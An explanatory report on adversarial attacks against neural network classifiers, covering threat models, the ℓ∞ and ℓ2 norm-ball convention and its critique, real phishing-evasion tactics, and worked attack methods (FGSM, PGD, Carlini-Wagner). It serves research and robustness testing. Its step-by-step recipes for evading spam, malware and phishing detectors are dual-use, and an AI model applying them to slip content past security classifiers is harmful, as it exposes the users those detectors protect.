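# Adversarial attacks on neural networks, and why most defences guard only against small pixel changes

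## What an adversarial attack is

An adversarial attack on a neural network is an attempt to make the network give a wrong or forbidden output by feeding it an input built for that purpose, called an adversarial example. The input can be a photograph with a faint pattern laid over it, a road sign with stickers on it, a malicious file padded with harmless content, or a carefully worded request to a chatbot. Some attacks have happened outside the laboratory. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, reports that researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples that a commercial detector of phishing pages (fake websites that imitate real ones) had marked as uncertain. The attackers had used simple tricks such as cropping, masking or blurring images, rather than the mathematical optimisation found in most research papers on the subject.

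*Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) defines an adversarial example narrowly, as a natural-looking input that results from a small, well-crafted change to a real input, such as a picture of a panda, and makes the model answer wrongly. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) include any input that an attacker has designed to cause a mistake, whether or not it is close to an original. This report uses the wider definition because the narrow one excludes attacks such as a sticker or a reworded request.

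### How a classifier turns numbers into an answer

A computer represents a greyscale picture of a handwritten 3, 28 pixels wide and 28 high, as a list of 784 numbers, each between 0 and 1. A classifier is a function that takes such a list x and returns a score fᵢ(x) for each class i, here the digits 0 to 9. Its answer is the class with the highest score, C(x) = arg maxᵢ fᵢ(x). A neural network computes the scores through layers of weighted sums with simple nonlinear steps between them, and training adjusts the weights.

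The loss is a number that measures how badly the scores fit the correct label. A common choice is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct class. If the correct class is "3", a probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1, and a probability of 0.1 gives a loss of about 2.3. The gradient gives the rate at which the loss rises as each number that goes into it increases. Training uses the gradient with respect to the weights to change them so that the loss falls. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and uses the gradient with respect to the 784 pixels to change the pixels so that the loss rises. The attack succeeds once the altered picture crosses the decision boundary between the pictures that the network labels "3" and those it labels "7", where the two scores are equal.

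### From spam filters to image networks

In *Wild Patterns*, Biggio and Roli (2017) date the field to 2004, when Nilesh Dalvi and colleagues, and soon after Daniel Lowd and Christopher Meek, studied how spam gets past filters. The filters were linear, meaning they gave each word a weight and added up the weights. A spammer could therefore misspell the words that counted most against the message and add words typical of legitimate email. By starting with the words that had the largest weights, the spammer could get past the filter with only a few changes and keep the message readable.

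For some years researchers hoped that nonlinear classifiers would resist attacks better than linear ones. In 2013 Nedim Šrndić and Pavel Laskov reported that their most aggressive evasion strategy got only 0.025% of malicious PDF files past a nonlinear support vector machine (a type of classifier that predates today's deep networks), and suspected that its nonlinearity was the reason. Biggio and Roli reply that the strategy was suited to linear models, so its failure showed little about how an attack designed for nonlinear models would do.

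In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, first presented in 2013, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), including Šrndić and Laskov, attacked a classifier by following the gradient of its own score. They demonstrated the method on a 28 × 28 picture of a 3, using a linear support vector machine that had to tell 3s from 7s. They allowed a total change of 5,000 grey levels over the whole picture, or about six per pixel if spread evenly. The classifier soon labelled the picture "7", although it only weakly resembled one.

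Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found the same phenomenon while trying to understand what deep networks had learned, and gave adversarial examples their name. For a picture x and a wrong label l, they looked for the smallest change r, measured by ordinary distance, that made the network label x + r as l. According to Biggio and Roli, they expected the background or the shape of the object to change. Instead, the changes were almost invisible. AlexNet, a leading image network of the time, classified the original photographs correctly but labelled all the altered versions "ostrich".

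Their tests on handwritten digits also suggest why nobody had found such inputs by chance. Adversarial changes with a typical size of about 0.06 per pixel cut the attacked network's accuracy to 0%. Random noise about sixteen times as strong made the digits hardly readable, yet 51% of them were still labelled correctly. The adversarial digits also fooled networks they weren't made for. In two small multi-layer networks, digits altered to fool other models caused errors in 2% to 48% of cases, depending on the pair of models, while random noise of comparable size caused none.

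In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argue that networks are vulnerable because they behave largely linearly. In a weighted sum of 784 pixels, small changes that each match the sign of the pixel's weight add up to a large change in the score, while random changes mostly cancel out. This explains well why adversarial noise has a much larger effect than random noise, but Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, write that the field does not yet fully understand why the weakness exists.

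### What the attacker wants, knows and may change

A threat model states the attacker's goal, knowledge and permitted changes. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) treats it as part of the defence, because without one a claim of robustness is either impossible to refute or trivially false. A defence claimed to withstand changes up to a distance of 1.5 under one measure has not failed if someone breaks it under a different measure, although the break still matters to its users. The attacks discussed here target a finished model, unlike poisoning attacks, which tamper with the training data.

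An attacker may want any wrong answer or a particular one. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) writes the untargeted case as C(x′) ≠ y, where x′ is the adversarial example and y the true label, and the targeted case as C(x′) = y*, where y* is the class the attacker has chosen. Biggio and Roli instead use "targeted" for attacks on chosen inputs, and call attacks that aim for a chosen wrong class "error-specific". Often the attacker needs only one kind of error, as when a malware author wants a malicious program to pass as harmless. With a generative model, the goal may be a harmful text or image, which has no true label to compare against.

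An attacker with white-box access has the model's weights and can compute its gradients. An attacker with black-box access sees only the model's outputs, which may be scores or just the final label. Real cases fall in between, and NIST calls them grey-box. Hiding the weights protects a model less than one might expect. Biggio and colleagues tested this on PDF malware by simulating an attacker who knew the type of classifier and the features it used, but not its weights or training data. This attacker trained a substitute on 100 files labelled by the real detector, then attacked the substitute. The resulting files evaded the real detector almost as often as those made with full knowledge. Carlini and colleagues therefore advise defenders to assume, as cryptographers do, that the attacker knows everything about the defence except a few replaceable secrets.

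The permitted changes are the hardest part to state. Most papers on images use a norm ball, the set of all inputs within a fixed distance ε of the original, largely because it is precise enough to compute with. Two distances are common:

- The ℓ∞ distance is the largest change to any single value, maxᵢ |x′ᵢ − xᵢ|.
- The ℓ2 distance is the ordinary straight-line distance, √Σᵢ(x′ᵢ − xᵢ)².

On the 28 × 28 digit, an ℓ∞ limit of ε = 8/255 lets every pixel change by up to 8 of the 255 grey steps. If all 784 pixels change by the full amount, the ℓ2 distance is 28 × 8/255, or about 0.88. Changing a single pixel from 0 to 0.88 gives the same ℓ2 distance, but the change is 28 times the ℓ∞ limit. Because an ℓ2 ball allows large changes to a few pixels that an ℓ∞ ball would rule out, a value of ε is meaningful only when the norm is named. A pixel-level attack adds a small change to the pixel values and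 stays inside such a ball.

Two figures describe a classifier's performance. Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test inputs that it classifies correctly, and robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly under a stated attack. Carlini and colleagues point out that finding the true worst case within the changes the threat model permits usually takes too much computation, so testers approximate it with the attacks they have. A high robust accuracy may therefore mean that the model is strong or that the attack is weak.

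### Four kinds of input

A norm ball is only one way to limit an attacker. Gilmer and colleagues instead ask whether the attacker must start from a given input and what a person would still have to accept. In the strictest case, people must be unable to tell the altered input from the original. Someone illegally streaming a boxing match can visibly crop or distort the picture, as long as viewers can still follow the fight. Other attackers need only an input that looks or sounds unsuspicious, or one that carries certain content, and the least restricted can use any input. According to *SoK* (2024), a study of what attackers know, research began with invisible and content-preserving changes and only more recently moved on to unsuspicious and content-constrained inputs. Altered records, programs and network traffic must also follow rules that don't apply to photographs.

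An adversarial change can be too small to see, as in the classic "ostrich" photographs. Szegedy and colleagues report an average distortion of 0.0065 on a scale where each pixel value runs from 0 to 1. That is less than two steps on a 0-to-255 scale.

An adversarial attack can change a picture visibly while keeping its meaning. In *Semantic Adversarial Examples*, Hosseini and Poovendran (2018) recoloured small photographs of animals and vehicles. They shifted the hue of all pixels by one amount and the colourfulness by another, and left the brightness alone. A person can still recognise a frog or truck in strange colours. Without using a gradient, they tried up to 1,000 random pairs of shifts per picture until the network erred. VGG16, a standard image network, classified 93.6% of the original pictures correctly, but only 5.7% under this attack. A network that Aleksander Mądry and colleagues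 had trained to resist small pixel changes fell from 87.3% to 8.4%.

An adversarial input can look plausible but break a domain constraint, a rule that every real input of its kind obeys. *CaFA* (Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a phishing detector that works from a record of a web page's properties. An attack that changes the numbers may produce a record in which 100% of the links are empty and 20% lead to other sites. Each figure is ordinary by itself, and someone skimming the record could easily miss the problem, but no real page can have both. The same record also has a more obvious fault, a value of 0.5 in a yes-or-no field.

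Such inputs can distort a test badly. In *Constrained Network Adversarial Attacks*, Grini, Taheri and colleagues (2025) ran seven well-known attacks against a network intrusion detector and checked whether the results obeyed the rules of the traffic, such as that a connection uses exactly one protocol and that the service fits the protocol. For the worst attack, 80.3% of the adversarial examples fooled the model but were invalid, so no attacker could have sent them. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025), a systematic review, found that 28 studies enforced rules that tie one field to another, fewer than enforced limits on which fields may change or what values a field may take.

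Some adversarial attacks require the altered input to stay valid but not to look ordinary to a person. Biggio and colleagues, for example, attacked a detector that counts keywords in a PDF's structure. The altered file had to open and still do its harm. Removing an object can corrupt a PDF, but the format lets anyone append a new version with extra objects, so they allowed the attack only to raise the keyword counts. Adding five to ten keywords was enough to get a malicious file past a linear classifier almost every time.

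### What "semantic attack" means

The term "semantic attack" has no settled meaning. Hosseini and Poovendran introduced "semantic adversarial examples" for images changed by any amount that still show the same object. Wang, Song and colleagues (2026) use the term more strictly in *Systematic Discovery of Semantic Attacks in Online Map Construction through Conditional Diffusion*. Their attack searches for realistic shadows or wet patches that make a self-driving car's software misread the road, while the road's true layout stays the same. In *Exploring Semantic-constrained Adversarial Example with Instruction Uncertainty Reduction* (2025), a generator produces an image to fit a label such as "castle", without starting from an original picture.

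Other authors apply the word "semantic" to changes that people can barely see. *A Survey of Secure Semantic Communications* (2025) describes "semantic adversarial attacks" as barely noticeable perturbations against systems that transmit meaning extracted by a neural network. *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception* (2026) uses "semantic substitution" for cases where a model that reads images and text mistakes one piece of content for another after changes of at most 4/255 per pixel. There, "semantic" describes the effect on the model, while the attack itself is an ordinary pixel-level one.

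From here on, a semantic attack is one that changes something meaningful in the input, such as colour, pose, style or scene content, while the correct answer stays the same. An attack inside a norm ball is still a pixel-level attack, however large its effect. "Plausible" means that a person looking at the input would accept it as ordinary, and "valid" means that the input obeys all the domain constraints and could exist in the real system. Grini and colleagues use "plausible" for inputs that an attacker could produce, which is closer to "valid" as defined here. An input can have either property without the other. The phishing record could pass a quick look but is impossible, while a PDF stuffed with odd keywords may look strange to an analyst and still open.

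## Deciding which changes the attacker may make

Before attacking a model, a tester must decide which changes the attacker may make. For images, the usual choice is a norm ball, the set of all images within a fixed distance of the original. Ian Goodfellow, who did much to establish this choice, calls it a toy game in *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018), one that suits basic research but has little bearing on most practical problems. He did not intend it as a model of real attackers.

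### Why the norm ball became the standard

The norm ball lets a benchmark test a classifier on pictures that nobody has labelled. An attacker can submit any picture, but a benchmark has correct answers only for its own pictures, and paying people to label every attack image is slow and expensive. Goodfellow therefore carried labels over to nearby pictures. If a photograph shows a frog, every picture within a small enough distance also shows a frog, so a program can score the classifier on all of them. The ball's radius, ε, should be as large as possible without changing the class, because a larger ball covers more of the possible inputs. Goodfellow says people often wrongly think ε has to be small so that nobody can see the change.

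Goodfellow preferred ℓ∞ to ℓ2 for deciding when a changed image should keep its original label. In MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, the closest pair with different labels under ℓ2 was a 4 and a 9, at a distance of 2.83. (Goodfellow left out the 1s because many of them look like 7s.) Adding random noise of up to 0.3 to every pixel of a 4 moved it by 4.8 but left it readable. Under ℓ2, the harmless noise was therefore a bigger change than turning the 4 into the 9. Under ℓ∞, the noise measured 0.3, and the closest pair of different digits was 0.76 apart.

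The ball also makes attacks easy to compute. An attacker who follows the gradient may step outside the ball, but can get back in by clipping each value to between xᵢ − ε and xᵢ + ε. If a pixel value starts at 0.50 and the limit is 0.03, a step to 0.56 is clipped to 0.53. Nobody has such a simple rule for returning to the set of pictures that still show a frog. Attacks that take little computation in turn made adversarial training practical, since it needs new adversarial examples throughout.

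The same simplicity makes it easier to prove that an attack will fail. Because each value has a known minimum and maximum, a program can work out, layer by layer, a range that must contain each of the network's scores. If the lowest possible score for "frog" is above the highest possible score for every other class, no attack inside the ball can succeed.

A fixed ball also lets researchers rank defences. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) set up a public leaderboard that tests models with AutoAttack, a fixed series of four attacks. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the limits on the size of the change are 8/255 for ℓ∞ and 0.5 for ℓ2. On ImageNet, a much larger collection, the ℓ∞ limit is 4/255. The leaderboard excluded networks whose gradients are zero, networks whose answers are partly random, and networks that run an optimisation while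 classifying, because such designs often make standard attacks fail without making the model more robust. RobustBench also ranks models on natural image corruptions, but no attacker picks the worst case in those tests.

*VanillaBench* (2026) still describes RobustBench as the most widely used benchmark of its kind, but notes that RobustBench lists no undefended models, so readers cannot see how much a defence reduces clean accuracy.

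All this made small pixel changes the easiest problem to work on. Gilmer and colleagues found well over fifty defence papers that used the same rules, under which the attacker receives a random test picture and may make any change to it up to size ε. They knew of no applied work that had used these rules to secure a real system. Goodfellow and the others who devised the rules had hoped that a defence that succeeded under them would also work against other attacks. According to Gilmer and colleagues, the best defences were optimised directly for the benchmark score, and their robustness did not seem to extend to other attacks.

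Research on the security of machine learning has also concentrated on images. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2022), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues reviewed all 88 papers on the subject from four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. They found that 63% ran their tests on images, while only 5% dealt with malware, phishing or network intrusion. The norm ball can't be the only reason for this focus, since image networks were popular anyway. Researchers also applied the norm ball to other data, where, according to *On the Robustness of Domain Constraints* (2021), it is often an arbitrary limit on the attacker.

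### Harmless changes outside the ball

A CIFAR-10 picture has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, for a total of 3,072 values between 0 and 1. Under an ℓ∞ limit of ε = 8/255, or about 0.031, the largest possible ℓ2 distance from the original picture is √3,072 × 8/255, or about 1.74. The table compares that maximum with two harmless changes. The last row assumes a picture that is black on the left and white on the right, with a vertical edge between them.

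| Change | ℓ∞ distance | ℓ2 distance | Inside the ball? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change every value by 8/255 | 0.031 | 1.74 | Yes, just |
| Brighten every value by 20/255 | 0.078 | 4.35 | No, 2.5 times the limit |
| Move the edge by one pixel | 1 | 9.80 | No, 32 times the limit |

Brightening a picture of a frog doesn't change what it shows, and few people would notice that the edge had moved. A defence can therefore have a perfect score inside the ball of small pixel changes and still fail when someone adjusts the brightness or shifts the camera slightly.

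Raising ε does not solve this. To include the moved edge, ε would have to be 1, and a ball of that size contains every possible picture. Even at 0.5, an attacker could turn any photograph into a plain grey square. Gilmer and colleagues similarly point out that, among pictures at equal distance from an original, some look almost identical to it to people and others look obviously different.

### Harmful changes inside the ball

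The ball can also contain changes that alter the correct answer. If the model keeps its original answer after such a change, and is therefore wrong, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, call the altered picture an invariance-based adversarial example. An ordinary attack instead changes the model's answer while the correct answer stays the same.

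They tested this on MNIST. For each digit, a program searched images of other digits, rotated or shifted them slightly, and used the closest match to alter the original within the ℓ∞ limit. One of the researchers also altered digits by hand, in an image editor that enforced the limit. Forty people then labelled the results. An attack counted as successful if at least 70% of the labellers agreed on a new label.

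| ℓ∞ limit | Labels changed by the program | Labels changed by hand |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

They then tried these digits on a model whose designers had proved that, for at least 87% of the test digits, no change of up to 0.4 could change the model's correct label. The proof was correct, but it assumed that the original label was still right after the change. On the program's 100 digits at that limit, the model gave the original label 96% of the time but matched the human labels only 63% of the time. On the digits altered by hand, it matched the human labels 12% of the time, about as often as guessing would.

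Goodfellow's measurements suggest why 0.4 is too large. The closest 4 and 9 he measured were 0.76 apart, so the picture halfway between them is 0.38 from each. A model that withstood every change of up to 0.4 to both digits would have to label that picture both "4" and "9".

Defences made this kind of error more common. On successful examples at a limit of 0.3, an undefended network agreed with people 33% of the time, while a network adversarially trained at that limit never did. Tramèr and colleagues also trained models with increasing values of ε and found that those trained to ignore larger changes more often ignored changes that mattered.

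A better distance formula is unlikely to remove the problem. Suppose the distance between two pictures of the same class were always smaller than the distance between pictures of different classes. One labelled example of each class would then be enough to classify every picture, by finding the nearest example. Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding such a distance is as hard as solving the classification task itself.

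For photographs, changes within the usual limits are less likely to alter the correct label. Tramèr and colleagues cite work in which changes of 25/255, about three times the RobustBench limit, reliably misled people on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, a change of 16/255, four times the limit for that dataset, can make a cat look like a print on a shower curtain. At the limits themselves, 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet, the correct label probably stays the same in most cases, so the main fault of the standard ball for photographs is that it leaves out many other changes an attacker could make.

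### The critique by Gilmer and colleagues

Gilmer and colleagues asked who would ever need to stay inside the ball of small pixel changes, and looked for a realistic example of each kind of attacker they had described.

| What the attacker may submit | Starts from a given input? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A change nobody can detect | Yes | None found |
| Any change that keeps the content | Yes | Getting an intimate photograph of a particular person past a filter |
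| Anything that looks or sounds ordinary | No | Hiding a command to a voice assistant in a television advertisement |
| Anything that carries the required content or function | No | Spam, malware |
| Anything at all | No | Unlocking a stolen phone that uses face recognition |

The standard rules most closely match the first row, the only row without a convincing example. Attackers may prefer a change that is hard to see, but if an invisible change fails, they can use a visible one or start from another picture.

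Papers often justify the rules with the example of a stop sign altered to fool self-driving cars. Gilmer and colleagues reply that anyone who wants to cause a crash can knock the sign over or put a bag over it. Doing so takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light and from any angle. A driver avoiding traffic cameras can likewise buy a clear spray meant to make the number plate unreadable in photographs.

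An attacker may not need to change anything. In what Gilmer and colleagues call the test set attack, the attacker submits ordinary pictures until the model gets one wrong. Many defences lower accuracy on ordinary pictures, which makes this attack easier. In the same paper, co-author Goodfellow disagrees with judging security by the number of errors. He thinks it matters more how easily an attacker can find an error and repeat it, and attackers can use gradients to directly find errors that ordinary pictures would almost never reveal.

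The paper also tests the strongest MNIST defence at the time, a network by Aleksander Mądry and colleagues that withstood ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.3. Gilmer and colleagues left the strokes of each digit alone and changed the background by any amount. The digits stayed readable, but the network's accuracy fell to 0%. They also tried drawing a single line across the digit at a random angle. Without using the network's weights, they typically needed six attempts to cause an error.

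### The case for keeping it as a first test

Carlini and colleagues accept that the norm ball poorly represents real threats. They defend it by arguing that a model that cannot withstand tiny changes will almost certainly fail against an attacker with more freedom. Croce and colleagues similarly call robustness to small changes "necessary but not sufficient".

This argument is good when the attacker can make any change in the ball. For example, someone who can upload any photograph can also upload one with a faint pattern on it. The argument is weaker for records and network traffic, where many points in the ball are invalid and so useless to an attacker. It is also weaker when the attacker can put a sticker on a sign but cannot control individual pixels.

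The other argument for norm limits is that other people can check the result. In *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) describe these limits as "tractable but incomplete". They want language model researchers to pick similarly measurable sub-problems, since no comparable measure of distance exists for prompts. They add that some limit is always necessary, because an attacker without one can usually beat any defence.

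Even with a clear formula, researchers have repeatedly overestimated robustness. Gilmer and colleagues count 18 defences that later attacks showed to be less robust than their designers had reported. Finding the exact worst case in the ball is NP-hard, so no known method is fast for every network. Still, critics could refute those 18 claims because they were precise. A claim that a defence resists "realistic changes" would have been much harder to disprove.

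Carlini and colleagues also give a reason for worst-case testing that applies even without an attacker. If a system fails once in a billion cases, a million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing the failure. Searching for the worst input is more likely to find it.

The norm ball is therefore a sensible first test for an image model whose attackers control the pixels, and a model that fails it needs work. But a model that passes may still fail on a brighter picture, so the tester also has to find out what changes the model's attackers really make.

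### What real attackers do

Apruzzese and colleagues took the 100 phishing pages that NIST mentions from the detector's records for July 2022 and counted the tricks in them. Of these pages, 25 changed the style of the company's name, 23 had a blurred logo, 20 used cropping and 16 left out the name. Some pages combined several tricks.

A norm ball does not describe phishing well. The phisher builds a page from scratch, and the victim never sees an original to compare it with. The page only has to look enough like a login form for someone to type in a password.

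Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot prove how an attacker made a given page. They also looked only at pages the detector was uncertain about, so the most successful attacks may be missing from their sample. The detector would have confidently passed any page that fooled it completely, and no analyst would have seen it.

In a 2021 evasion contest, contestants had to alter the code of ten phishing pages so that seven detectors missed them, while the pages still looked the same in a browser. Four teams succeeded completely. The winning team of two made 320 queries to the detectors over 42 days. The third-place contestant, working alone, needed 608 queries but finished in 12 days. The number of queries alone is therefore a poor measure of the effort an attack takes.

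Attackers on a real platform may not get many queries. According to Apruzzese and colleagues, Facebook checks a post for signs of automation, then checks the account, then the account's activity, and finally the content. Researchers usually attack the content classifier. A spammer whose post disappears usually can't tell which check caught it, so they learn little from the failure.

Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, asked 271 people who work with AI what outsiders can do with their systems. Only 4.1% reported that outsiders could both see the model and send it inputs, as a white-box attack requires, while 34.6% reported the access needed for a black-box attack. About 16% allowed fewer than 100 queries and about 16% allowed any number. Only 4.8% allowed between 100 and 1,000, the range that eight of the eleven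 black-box attacks in their comparison needed.

The 4.1% figure may be too low, because 48.1% of the participants said they fine-tuned models made by others. If the original model is public, an attacker can use it to develop an attack that may also work on the fine-tuned version.

*Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 12 professionals and found that those with education or work experience in security were more concerned about attacks on machine learning. A background in machine learning made no clear difference. The sample is too small to be conclusive, but the result is a reason to involve security staff when choosing the permitted changes.

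Whether attackers compute gradients is a separate question from what they change. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) calls gradient attacks on network intrusion detectors impractical, because outsiders can neither see nor query the model, and the features of the traffic constrain one another. It concludes that the drawbacks of most defences against these attacks outweigh the benefits in this setting. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) instead assumes that an attacker without gradients would carry out much the same attack by trying random changes and keeping the best. If so, a tester can use gradients to save time, as long as the test allows only changes that a real attacker could make.

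### Questions to answer before choosing

A tester should be able to answer these questions in writing before running an attack:

- What does the attacker gain from an error, and is there an easier way to get it? If knocking over the sign works just as well, a more robust classifier will not make the car safer.
- Does the attacker start from a particular input? Someone posting a photograph of one person does. A spammer can write a new message, so a limit on the distance from an original makes no sense.
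- Who has to accept the result? Viewers of an illegal stream will put up with a badly cropped picture, while a security guard may stop someone in an odd disguise. Malware may not have to convince a person at all, but it has to run.
- What can the attacker actually touch? It may be the pixel values, an object in front of the camera, or a few fields of a record whose other fields must stay consistent.
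- How many attempts does the attacker get, and what does each one reveal? A site that bans users after one forbidden upload faces a different attack from a service that returns scores without limit.
- How often will attacks happen, and what does each kind of mistake cost? Goodfellow compares an undefended ImageNet model with a defended one that is less accurate on clean pictures. If all errors cost the same, the defended model is the better choice only if at least 7.1% of its inputs are attacks.
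- If the answer is still a norm ball, which norm and which ε? People should look at pictures altered by the full amount and confirm that the labels still hold. The tester should also list the harmless changes that fall outside, such as the brighter frog, and test them separately.

When no formula can describe the changes an attacker may make, Gilmer and colleagues suggest collecting several families of changes that preserve an image's content, such as rotations, added lines and altered backgrounds. The developers leave some of these families out of training, and the tester then uses them to check how well the model performs on kinds of change it was not trained on.

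## Running a pixel-level attack

Once a tester has chosen a norm ball and a value of ε, an attack searches the ball for a picture that the model gets wrong. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 values, too many to try every combination, so each attack uses a different shortcut. The attack that needs the least computation is a sensible first choice, because a model that fails it needs no further testing.

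### One step: the fast gradient sign method

Goodfellow and colleagues introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which changes every pixel value once:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

L is the loss, y the correct label and ∇ₓL the gradient with respect to the pixels. The sign is +1 where raising a value raises the loss, and −1 where lowering it does. With ε = 8/255, a value of 0.50 becomes either 0.531 or 0.469. The size of the gradient at each pixel doesn't matter, because an ℓ∞ ball limits the change to each pixel separately. Finally, the attacker clips the values to the range 0 to 1.

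The attack needs only one gradient. On handwritten digits with ε = 0.25, it raised a simple linear classifier's error rate to 99.9% and a neural network's to 89.4%.

FGSM does much worse when the attacker wants a particular wrong answer. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) searched for the smallest ε that worked, with no upper limit. FGSM still produced a randomly chosen target class for only 42% of digits and 2% of ImageNet photographs. Withstanding FGSM is therefore very weak evidence that a model is robust.

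### Why tiny changes add up

Take a linear classifier that answers "frog" when its score is above zero. It multiplies each of the 3,072 values of a picture by a weight of +0.01 or −0.01 and adds up the results. If the attacker changes each value xᵢ by δᵢ, the score changes by Σwᵢδᵢ. With every change limited to ε, the score falls furthest when δᵢ = −ε · sign(wᵢ), and it then falls by

ε · Σ|wᵢ| = 8/255 × 3,072 × 0.01 ≈ 0.96

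A frog image with a score of 0.5 ends up at −0.46, so the classifier no longer classifies it as a frog. Changes of just over 4/255 would have been enough. Random changes of 8/255 up or down would typically move the score by only about 0.017 (√3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255).

With n inputs and weights of average magnitude m, the score can move by εmn. At the same ε, an attacker can therefore move the score further on a larger picture, as long as the weights don't shrink to compensate. For a linear classifier, FGSM finds the worst case exactly. When Goodfellow and colleagues used it on a linear model trained to distinguish 3s from 7s, the error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% at ε = 0.25.

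Neural networks are nonlinear, but they can behave almost linearly. Carlini and Wagner moved step by step along the straight line from an original picture to its adversarial version. The raw score of the attacker's chosen class changed almost linearly, with a correlation above 0.9.

Other measurements show that the linear explanation is incomplete. If a network were exactly linear inside the ball, one step would lower accuracy as much as twenty. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) attacked their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network. Its accuracy was 56.1% after one FGSM step and 45.8% after twenty smaller steps. They also found successful changes that pointed partly against the gradient at the original picture, which would not happen with a linear model.

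The linear explanation also doesn't account for why the weights respond to patterns that people ignore. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Andrew Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) argues that photographs contain faint patterns that help to predict the right class, although people don't notice them. Networks learn these "non-robust features" because they improve accuracy, and an attacker can then alter them without visibly changing the picture.

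"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" describes an experiment that altered training pictures slightly so that a network gave them a chosen wrong label, then relabelled the pictures to match. A picture that looked like a dog might now be labelled "cat". A new network trained only on these pictures did far better than guessing on ordinary, correctly labelled pictures, although most of its training labels looked wrong to a person. The small changes must therefore have carried some real information about the chosen labels.

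Critics soon showed that this account is incomplete. Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that fooled a network, but a new network trained on them learned nothing useful, so some adversarial examples are just errors. Eric Wallace showed that a network can also learn from another network's mistakes on unaltered pictures, so the new network in the experiment may have partly picked up, through the labels, what the first one had learned. The experiment still supports the claim that some adversarial changes use genuine features, but not that all of them do. Neither result conflicts with the linear explanation, which concerns how small effects add up rather than what the weights have learned.

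### Many steps: projected gradient descent

Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats a smaller version of the FGSM step and computes a new gradient each time:

x⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾ = Π(x⁽ᵗ⁾ + α · sign(∇ₓL(x⁽ᵗ⁾, y)))

Here α is the step size, and Π returns the picture to the ball. The full procedure is:

1. Start from a random point in the ball around the original picture.
2. Compute the gradient at that point and move each value by α in the direction that raises the loss.
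3. Clip each value so that it stays within ε of the original and between 0 and 1.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a set number of times.
5. Restart from another random point, and count the attack as successful if any of the runs changes the answer.

In an ℓ2 ball, the attacker moves along the gradient itself, scaled to a fixed length. If the total change leaves the ball, the attacker shrinks all of it by the same factor. For example, if the limit is 0.5 and the change has grown to a length of 0.8, multiplying it by 0.625 brings it back to the edge.

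Mądry and colleagues varied the number of steps and starts on an adversarially trained MNIST network with ε = 0.3.

| Attack | Steps | Starts | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 98.8% |
| FGSM | 1 | 1 | 95.6% |
| PGD | 40 | 1 | 93.2% |
| PGD | 100 | 1 | 91.8% |
| PGD | 40 | 20 | 90.4% |
| PGD | 100 | 20 | 89.3% |

A tester who ran only FGSM would have reported an error rate of 4.4%, less than half the 10.7% that the strongest of these attacks produced.

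"Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" reported running projected gradient descent (PGD) from 100,000 random starting points around each of several pictures. The runs ended far apart, but their final losses were very similar. The paper therefore conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better than PGD. If so, a network that withstands PGD would withstand all such attacks. The conjecture depends on the gradients being informative, and researchers later found many networks whose robustness was badly overestimated by PGD with the usual settings.

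### Finding the smallest change: the Carlini-Wagner attack

FGSM and PGD look for the most damaging picture within a given ε, while other attacks look for the smallest change that fools the network. The second kind is useful when the tester isn't sure which ε to choose, because the smallest successful change for each picture gives the robust accuracy at every ε. If those changes are 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9 for four pictures, two of the four are still safe at an ε of 0.5.

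The best-known attack of this type is by Carlini and Wagner. For a target class t, its ℓ2 version minimises

‖δ‖₂² + c · g(x + δ), where g(x′) = max(maxᵢ≠ₜ zᵢ(x′) − zₜ(x′), −κ)

The zᵢ are the logits, the network's raw scores before it converts them into probabilities. If the target has a logit of 3 and the highest other logit is 5, g is 2. With κ = 0, g falls to zero once the target's logit reaches the highest other logit, and from then on only the size of the change matters. A larger κ makes the attack continue until the network is more confident in the wrong answer.

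The constant c sets the balance between changing the network's answer and keeping the change to the image small. If c is too small, the attack fails, and if it is too large, the image changes more than necessary. Carlini and Wagner therefore use a binary search to find the smallest c that works. In 70% of their tests, the resulting change to the image was within 5% of the best they could find, and in 98% it was within 30%.

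The altered picture must also have pixel values between 0 and 1. Clipping after each step can disrupt optimisers that build on their previous steps, so the attack sets x + δ = ½(tanh(w) + 1) and searches over w, which keeps the values in range for any w. Image files store grey levels as whole numbers, and rounding to them can undo a very small change. Carlini and Wagner rounded their pictures before counting successes and, where necessary, adjusted single pixels until the attack worked again.

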